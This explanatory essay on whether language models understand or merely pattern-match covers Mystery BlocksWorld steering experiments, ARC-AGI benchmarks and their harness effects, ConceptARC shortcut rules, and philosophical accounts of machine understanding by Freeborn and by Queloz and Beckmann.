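Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave 300 four-block puzzles to several models, in both versions.

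| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the highest accuracy on both versions. It wrote about 16,000 tokens per disguised puzzle, compared with 3,600 for an ordinary one. The researchers then disguised the puzzles with 14 other sets of names, and QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, although the logic never changed. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. In one set the names were random strings, and the model identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the strings back. Its training data probably included some version of that disguise, so the researchers left the set out of most of their analysis.

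To study how the model represented each action, the researchers averaged its activations wherever the action's name appeared and subtracted the average over all actions, which left a pattern for that action. At first, the pattern for "attack", which meant "pick up" in one disguised version of the puzzle, had little in common with the patterns for the words that meant "pick up" in other versions. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, these patterns became more alike, while the patterns for different actions became less alike. The model was coming to represent the action's role in the puzzle as well as the word's usual meaning.

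The researchers then tested whether these patterns made a difference to the answers. Early in a new attempt, they replaced the activation $h$ for each action or relation with

$$\tfrac23 h+\tfrac13 v,$$

rescaled to its original size, where $v$ was the pattern from later in successful attempts. This improved accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points for some sets of names but by less on average. Patterns averaged over many disguises worked best, which suggests that what helped was the shared structure. In early layers even random patterns helped a little, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings of the words.

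In another test, they replaced the activations entirely with the averaged patterns. The model did better when each action received its own pattern than when they shuffled the patterns between actions. Subtracting the patterns lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than a shuffled control did. The effects are modest but all in the same direction.

This is some of the best evidence that a reasoning model can construct a representation to suit the problem it is given. When Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's written reasoning to the ordinary model QwQ was built from, that model's representations changed in much the same way, so the ability isn't limited to reasoning models. Training for reasoning seems to matter because it makes the model write enough text for the change to happen.

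It also doesn't explain why QwQ solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the disguised ones. This gap shows that the model still depended heavily on familiar words. Most people could write a list of translations and work from that if "open" meant "put down", though they would find it confusing too.

### The strongest models of 2026

The models in these studies are now old. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, which develops GPT-5.5, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that Apple's results came from a quirk in the training of obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gives no new scores on the four puzzles, so his claim still needs testing. It is plausible, because the three best models made no illegal moves in the 2026 sliding-puzzle results.

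Those results don't show whether such models still answer an altered question as if it were the familiar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, comes closer to testing that. It covers 18 models and 544 elementary questions, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them.

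The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related versions of a question. Occasional slips could explain most of that drop, because four independent answers, each 97% likely to be right, will all be right only $0.97^4\approx89\%$ of the time. The weakest models were far less consistent.

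The benchmark also overstates how often these models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% were to questions that required seeing something in an image correctly. The best models of late 2026 therefore still make mistakes that would surprise a person, but these are no longer mainly failures of verbal logic like those in the unpuzzles.

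### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kelly and colleagues also mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

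Nobody had solved the unit distance problem before, so the model could not have found the solution in its training data. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat answers they have seen. A high score on a benchmark is weaker evidence, because the questions may have leaked into the training text. Most of Google DeepMind's work with the mathematician Terence Tao, in which AI rediscovered or improved solutions to 67 problems, is also weaker evidence, because a rediscovered solution might have been in the training data.

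The worry that a model is "right for the wrong reasons" also applies less to proofs. When o1 answered "yes" to the chameleon unpuzzle, the answer could be correct even though the argument behind it was wrong. In a proof, the argument is part of the answer, so if every step follows, the reasons are good ones, however the model came to write them.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that reasoning models' results are impressive but doubts the usual account of how the models produce them. He thinks they perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. In his view, a model has absorbed a huge number of examples of reasoning steps and combines similar ones into an answer that something else can then check. The text it writes along the way helps it retrieve the right material, as muttering to oneself can jog the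 memory.

He has some evidence about the written steps. Quanta Magazine reports that his laboratory replaced the correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without harming a model's performance on a formal task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little effect on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. In another study, strings of dots could replace readable steps. These findings show that the text is an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer. They don't rule out reasoning, because the calculation may happen in the activations, and even dots let a model do more calculation.

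Outside checking doesn't remove the difficulty either. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, rely on Lean to reject bad attempts, but according to Bubeck, the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning without such help. Even with a checker, the model still has to produce a correct proof, because the checker can only verify it.

The disagreement depends on how much "approximate retrieval" covers. If it means finding a known solution and adjusting it slightly, the proofs are strong evidence against it. If it includes combining familiar steps into a long and correct argument that nobody has made before, it can explain the proofs, but it then also describes much of what mathematicians do. Kambhampati's view still makes the distinctive prediction that performance should suffer when the steps themselves are unfamiliar, even if the logic is simple. QwQ's results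 on Mystery BlocksWorld fit that prediction, and testing the strongest current models on newly disguised problems would show whether it still holds.

The proofs reveal little about a model's reliability, because one correct proof settles a problem no matter how many attempts failed before it. In the Tower of Hanoi and the unpuzzles, every mistake counts against the model. A model can therefore prove a new theorem and still miscount the coffee mugs. The miscount is good evidence that the model's abilities are uneven, but not that it found the proof by imitation.

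## ARC-AGI, a benchmark built to require adaptation to new tasks

Disguising a puzzle, as in Mystery BlocksWorld, makes it less familiar, but a model's training data, which covers much of the web, may still include something similar. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this problem in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a collection of puzzles that each follow a different rule. Some of the puzzles are secret, and only those count towards official scores.

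### Skill that data can buy

Chollet explained the design in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. KataGo, for example, trained on millions of games. High skill at a task is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle something its developers had not prepared it for.

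He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. Leaving aside some weights for the value of each task and the level of skill reached, a task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system met while learning. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Two programs that both solve 99.9% of random 15-puzzle boards are equally skilled, but if one studied a million solutions and the other studied ten, the second is far more intelligent by this definition.

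Comparing people and machines also requires that both have similar priors. ARC-AGI therefore relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together and move as wholes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark and describes its later history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### One puzzle

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, followed by a new grid. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the missing output exactly. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually receive a digit for each one. Here is a miniature example:

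| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 5 8 | 5 |
| Demonstration 3 | 6 4 1 | 4 |
| Test | 1 6 9 | ? |

The answer is 6, the colour in the middle. Three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning, and a memorised answer to another puzzle would not help.

### The first two versions

Language models scored poorly on version 1 for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The other contest results below come from the foundation's paper, except the last, which comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The systems were not all tested on the same secret puzzles.

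| Year | System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner, a search through hand-written operations | about 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | |
| 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7% | |
| 2024 | o3, with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | |
| 2025 | Contest winner | | 24% |
| 2026 | Contest winner | | 91.25% |

The 2024 contest entry used test-time training, in which the network kept adjusting its weights on the new puzzles during the test. The preview of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, was the first general language model to do well. Its training included ARC's public practice puzzles, which have the same format as the test, but not the secret puzzles it then solved.

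Version 2, from March 2025, kept the format and made the rules more complicated. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost of that year's winning system at 20 cents per task. A year later, four teams passed 85% with systems that ran without internet access.

The foundation doubts that these gains came only from better reasoning. Developers can have a model invent and solve ARC-like tasks, then check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, a secret puzzle may be close to the training data even though nobody has leaked it. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still included ARC's colours for the digits, such as "Green" for 3 and "Magenta" for 6.

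That shows familiarity with the format, but the familiarity didn't necessarily raise the score. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the format matters with a small experiment that replaces the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@" and leaves every rule intact. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the public test puzzles of version 1, and from 23.0% to 15.1% on those of version 2.

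So the model did depend on the usual digits to some extent. This may be because it was trained on ARC tasks, or because it has seen more grids of numbers than grids of punctuation. It still kept more than four fifths of its accuracy on version 1 with symbols that it had probably never seen used this way.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In the main study, Beger and colleagues examined competence as well as performance by checking whether correct grids came from the ideas the designers had in mind. They used ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format, with 480 test grids built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to write a rule along with the output grid. The researchers classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong.

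The miniature puzzle above follows one of their examples. For the original, Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the values that occur least often, or the only one if there was just one. This rule also fits all three demonstrations above and gives the right answer on the test grid. In the first demonstration, 7 is the only value that occurs once, and in the other two the middle value happens to be the second smallest. But for an input of 8 2 5 the rule would give 5, while the middle colour is 2.

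A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no numerical order. The rule depends on the digits, which are an incidental feature of how the models received the puzzle. It is a shortcut in the usual sense, except that the models found it in three examples instead of learning it from millions.

Not all the odd rules gave the right answer. One task required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong grid.

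The next table gives results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. In the last column, the figures for text input and for people are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | All grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
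| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 39% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 21% | 24% |
| People | Images | 73% | 7% | at least 54% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct grids relied on an unintended rule. About half of its wrong grids also came from an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration.

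With images, the scores understate how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated it more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they often misjudged the grid's size. For example, o3 scored 29% but stated the intended rule 40% of the time.

The human figures are less complete. Nobody collected rules from people whose grids were wrong, and about 19% of the rules for correct grids were unclear or missing. If the intended rule was as common among these as among the rest, people had both the intended rule and a correct grid in about 67% of cases. People also never saw the digits, so they could not fall for numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models were based on scores obtained with digits. That is a fair reply to those claims, but it does not show how much of the difference between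 people and models comes from the solver and how much from the input.

A written rule may also differ from what the model did, as with Claude's account of how it added two numbers. In this study, the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of what the model did. But the rules often changed between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the grids, the rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases. A model that gives the intended rule in one run and a numerical rule in another has the concept but doesn't reliably prefer it.

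### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each action. There are no instructions. Language models are told only that they are playing a game and should win, so they have to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys.

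Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Twenty-five games are public, 55 are semi-private and used for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the annual contest. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person takes $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the model takes $a_l$, the score for that level is

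$$S_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\;\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with zero for an unfinished level. The score for a game is the average over its levels, weighted so that level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much and so on, with a cap so that speed on some levels cannot make up for leaving others unfinished. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. In practice it would score nothing, because official runs end once the agent has used five times the human number.

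Squaring makes the percentages easy to misread. A model would score 25% if it finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people. It would score $10/15$, or 67%, on a five-level game if it matched people on the first four levels but never finished the last.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on how the foundation selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The human baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

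Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low scores of those two later models to three kinds of mistake. The models identified what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it, mistook the game for a different one from their training, or finished a level without learning from it how the game worked.

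### What the models were not allowed to remember

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could then read only its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

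OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

These games are different from the ones used for the 7.8% score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the 30.2% seems to be an official score on the harder private games, in which case the comparison unfairly favors OpenAI. The more relevant comparison here, of GPT-5.6 Sol with itself, does not have this problem.

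It also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. A model that beats a level and then loses the reasoning it used will look as though it never learned the game. But forgetting cannot account for every mistake ARC Prize listed, because it does not explain why a model would mistake one game for another.

The foundation kept the harness plain because, when a harness is built around particular games, much of the system's intelligence may come from the people who designed it. In earlier tests, researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also wrote a program that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

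OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this and, according to The Decoder, considers general-purpose settings fair as long as developers did not make them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he thinks is tolerable if the settings and costs are public.

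### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
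|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned before each move with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. A player who remembers what she has worked out doesn't need to think as long about each move as one who keeps forgetting. This doesn't easily explain the gain in the bottom row, where the model did no extra reasoning and so should have had little to preserve. That gain may have come mainly from compaction.

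With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize, Chollet's foundation, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that leading models generally act about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics.

Astra's notes to itself suggest how it did this. In a game with coloured arms that the player can lengthen and rotate, it invented a shorthand that numbers the arms by colour. The entry `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` is a plan for two arms, and `9−=(39,4)` records that clicking a particular cell shortens arm 9. In another game, it noted the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything.

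ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models, and they do describe the state of the game and how actions change it. This doesn't show that Astra relied on them, just as finding a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT didn't by itself show that the model used it. ARC Prize reports no experiment that edits the notes, though it would be easy to change one coordinate and see whether the model clicks in the wrong place.

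Some better evidence comes from a third harness, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting and another to predict patrol movements. A further program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra was therefore treating its rules as hypotheses to test against the game, although the result depends on both the model and its tools.

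According to Faisal, by December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The gap was larger for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

### Adaptation, practice or a better memory

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores to the harness. That is true in the sense that nothing else had changed, but the harness gave Astra only its own earlier thoughts and a summary of its own history. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two aids in July and scored 38.3% on easier games, so the difference between that score and Astra's 99.9% must come from the model.

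The harness also cannot explain the rise in the standard scores, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. But the early results did make the models look worse than they were. A score below 1% was evidence that a model could not learn these games under those conditions, and many readers probably took it to mean that the model could not learn them at all. Readers could make the same mistake about Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-puzzle models, which scored zero when each request left out the earlier boards.

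It is unclear what improved. The foundation had already concluded that developers trained their models, by accident or on purpose, on masses of tasks like those in versions 1 and 2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly criticizes laboratories for tuning their systems to ARC's logic. Developers could have done the same with games, since the 25 public ones show the format and a model can write thousands more. If they did, the private games might be in-distribution for Astra, much as drawings were for a CLIP model trained on the web.

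Deliberate preparation can help contest entries achieve high scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for the games. The agent tries a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Its weights were not trained on the test games, so it learned anything it knew about a particular game while playing it. But Frieder designed the procedure for ARC and attributes the result to many separate design and training choices.

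Players can't win an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people by recalling the solution to another game, because they have to discover the rules as they play. But practice on similar games could help a model adapt by teaching it how to look for the rules, for example by trying each key once and watching what moves. People who have played many video games have had that practice too.

ARC-AGI-3's score counts only the actions inside the game, while Chollet's definition divides by all relevant experience, including whatever came before the test. By the score's count, Astra learns faster than most people, but if it first trained on a million artificial games, its efficiency in Chollet's original sense could be very low. OpenAI would have to disclose the training data for anyone to know. The score also excludes cost. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC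 Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

The evidence best supports the view that Astra adapts to new games of this kind, though they may cover a narrower range than the word "new" suggests. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A more informative test would keep the need to explore but change the format, perhaps by using sounds instead of grids or rules that shift partway through. Testers could also borrow from ConceptARC by asking the model to state the rules it found, then giving it a level where a likely shortcut fails. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will instead test whether models can invent new ideas.

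## What understanding adds to correct answers

GPT-6 Astra, run with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning, finished most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. If a system can do that, it isn't obvious what else "understanding" would describe. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that deep learning provokes two contradictory reactions, that a model could not possibly succeed at one thing without understanding and that it could not possibly fail at another if it understood anything. Both reactions infer understanding or its absence from performance. Whether such inferences are sound depends on what understanding is, and people who disagree about AI often mean different things by the word.

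### Form, capability and outputs

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made one of the best-known arguments against understanding in language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, because its training data contains only form.

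Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. Once it has learned which messages tend to follow which, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

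The bear example turns part of the argument into a prediction about behaviour. That prediction has held up poorly, since language models now handle many requests with no close match in their training text. Their success doesn't refute the argument's definition of understanding, though. If understanding requires a link to things outside language, good answers alone can't show that a model understands.

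Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample, because it trained only on lists of moves and still formed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict moves. But the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, and it is much less clear that text determines what a bear is. Many current models also train on images, and some control robots, so they no longer learn from "form alone".

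People on the other side argue that models do things nobody trained them to do, and that the best explanation is that they understand something. This argument is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. For the X-ray detectors, the rival explanation was that they were relying on a metal marker in the corner of the image.

In a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited the poll in their 2023 survey of the debate and suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting the methods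 that psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain themselves.

A third attitude is that none of this matters as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, call this indifferentism and say that people practise it more often than defend it in print.

### Understanding as an internal model

Freeborn offers a deliberately thin definition of understanding that both sides could use to identify where they disagree. It requires neither consciousness nor language. By this definition, a system understands a property of a target to the extent that it contains an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links called bridge principles connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. For Othello-GPT, the target is the game and the property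 is which moves are legal. The internal model is the representation of the board in its activations, and the bridge principles include the convention that each token names a square.

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn compares description lengths. Let $L(D)$ be the number of bits needed to list the data, $L(H)$ the number needed to state a hypothesis, and $L(D\mid H)$ the number needed for whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if

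$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D).$$

The table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, so listing them takes about 87,000 bits. The instruction to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113 takes a few hundred bits and produces every answer in the table.

Applying this to a network is harder. Freeborn trained a network on that table, and its design implies roughly 400,000 weights, which would take far more space to write out than the table itself. He therefore refers to an "effective" description length, which measures the rule the network follows rather than the weights that implement it. But measuring that requires first working out a good deal about the rule.

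Compression isn't enough anyway, because "grass means cow" is a very short rule. Freeborn adds a robustness test. Let $\hat p(\omega)$ be the system's prediction in situation $\omega$, and let $\pi$ be a change that leaves alone whatever determines the property. Then we should find

$$\hat p(\omega)\approx\hat p(\pi(\omega))$$

for every such change. Moving a cow from a pasture to a beach is a change of this kind, and the grass rule fails. Someone still has to choose which changes are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on our interests, much as Geirhos and colleagues accepted that the intended solution depends on the beholder.

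Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position by interpolating between his observations, so he understood a little about its orbit. Kepler understood more with his ellipse, and Newton more still with his law of gravity. By this standard, the transformer that predicted orbits from the shape of an ellipse understood them about as well as Kepler did, which seems right.

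One of Freeborn's examples suggests that his definition of understanding may be too weak. He trained a network with 4,481 weights to reproduce a formula whose value is zero on the surface of a ring. He extracted the surface where the network's output was zero and found that it had one hole, as a ring does, although the training data contained no explicit information about holes. He concludes that the network understands this property. But any sufficiently close approximation of the formula has a zero surface with one hole, and a separate program extracted the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn's definition requires the system to derive its own predictions. He treats the program as part of the system in one passage and as the investigator's tool in another, and the network understands the hole only if the program is part of the system.

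### Why Freeborn calls it fractured

Freeborn contrasts this thin understanding with a scientific ideal, in which a few explicit principles account for many phenomena. He argues that deep networks usually fall short of this ideal in predictable ways. Their internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the subject. Their skill comes from many local rules, so a small difference in the input can change which rule applies. Some of the rules hold only in the training data. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

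Freeborn argues that training does little to favour a tidier solution. A large network can fit the same data with a patchwork or with a unified rule. The patchwork is often easier to reach by small improvements, and once the loss is low, nothing pushes the network to reorganise. Modular addition is an exception, which he attributes to weight decay and the simplicity of the rule, although grokking can also happen without weight decay.

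People can build the unity into a model themselves. Freeborn fitted Brahe's observations of Mars with two systems. One learned curves of the planet's position in the sky against the date. The other could only adjust the parameters of an elliptical orbit, and its fit gave an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096, close to the modern 0.093. Its account was more compact because Freeborn had specified an ellipse in advance. As he says, it is debatable how much of the credit belongs to the network.

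The hypothesis would explain both reactions to AI, since a patchwork of real regularities will produce real successes and strange failures. But it doesn't sharply separate machines from people. Freeborn points out that a physicist who catches a ball isn't solving Newton's equations, and that most human understanding is probably unspoken and piecemeal too.

### Deciding when to trust an answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that nobody who relies on AI can avoid asking whether it understands. Suppose a model gives a doctor an unexpected diagnosis for a puzzling patient, and she must decide whether to act on it. Describing the model as a long series of matrix multiplications is accurate but doesn't help her, because the description would be equally accurate if the diagnosis were absurd. Calling it pattern-matching doesn't help either until she says which patterns she would trust. Presumably she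 would trust patterns based on how the disease produces its symptoms, but not patterns based on how often medical words appear together. In making that choice, she is distinguishing between understanding a disease and parroting medical language.

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis can't rely on its benchmark record alone, because a model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark by using shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would be better evidence, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which is what she is asking the model. So she needs to know what inside the model carries over from earlier cases to this one. She might ask whether its answer would change correctly if the causes changed, whether it would stay the same under irrelevant changes, or whether it fits what the model says about treatment. Philosophers have already proposed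 each of these as the mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument, because the doctor ends up asking about understanding even if she avoids the word.

The argument works against indifferentism only where conditions can change. A hospital could test the model on a random sample of its own unusual patients and rely on the measured accuracy without examining how the model works. This would be reasonable as long as new patients came from the same distribution. After a shift, the measured accuracy no longer applies, and the hospital needs some reason to think that the model's method still works.

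This argument achieves less against the sceptics, because it shows only that we need a term for reliable sensitivity to how a disease works. Bender and Koller could accept that and still deny that the model means anything by "diagnosis". Queloz and Beckmann allow for this when they write that the concept of understanding, or "a recognisable descendent of it", returns.

### One answer from many mechanisms

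Queloz and Beckmann think the ordinary concept of understanding needs changing before it fits language models. We assume that a person's ability to explain a subject, use it and spot mistakes in it comes from a single grasp of that subject. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on a shared table, add their own and leave. Some of the notes are expert and others are poor guesses, nobody presides, and on the last day the jury still has to return a single verdict. The days correspond to the layers of the network and the table to the activations passed between them. They call this condition polyphony.

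Some of the evidence comes from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The patient's symptoms had activated a group of related representations of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these had activated representations of its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representations, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system that was also represented in the model. So the model was using the diagnosis of preeclampsia to choose its original question.

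Whole procedures can have substitutes as well. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the language model GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections. The searches kept finding sets with little overlap. So if a model answers correctly without the mechanism a researcher has identified, she can't conclude that it guessed, because it may have used another sound mechanism.

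Finding a crude heuristic in a model also doesn't settle whether the model understands the task. Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 would not be enough by itself, but Claude combines it with an exact last digit to get the right answer.

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from sound circuitry. Circuitry is sound in their sense when the relations among its internal components roughly match those of the subject matter, the case activates the components, the model applies them correctly, and they control the output. The depth of understanding depends on how accurate and general the components are, and its hold depends on how reliably they control what the model does. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests a lost unity, whereas parallel mechanisms can back each other up.

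The two accounts probably differ less on particular models than on the ideal. Freeborn would call Claude's way of adding a patchwork, and Queloz and Beckmann would call it a coalition, but both would want to know over what range of cases it works. The larger difficulty with the polyphonic account is practical. Nobody can yet fully trace the workings of the largest models, so the doctor cannot check most of the conditions. Queloz and Beckmann suggest unfamiliar test cases and changes of wording as partial evidence. These are better evidence than a benchmark score, but they are still tests of behaviour, which are inadequate according to the reintroduction argument.

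### What wide robustness would prove

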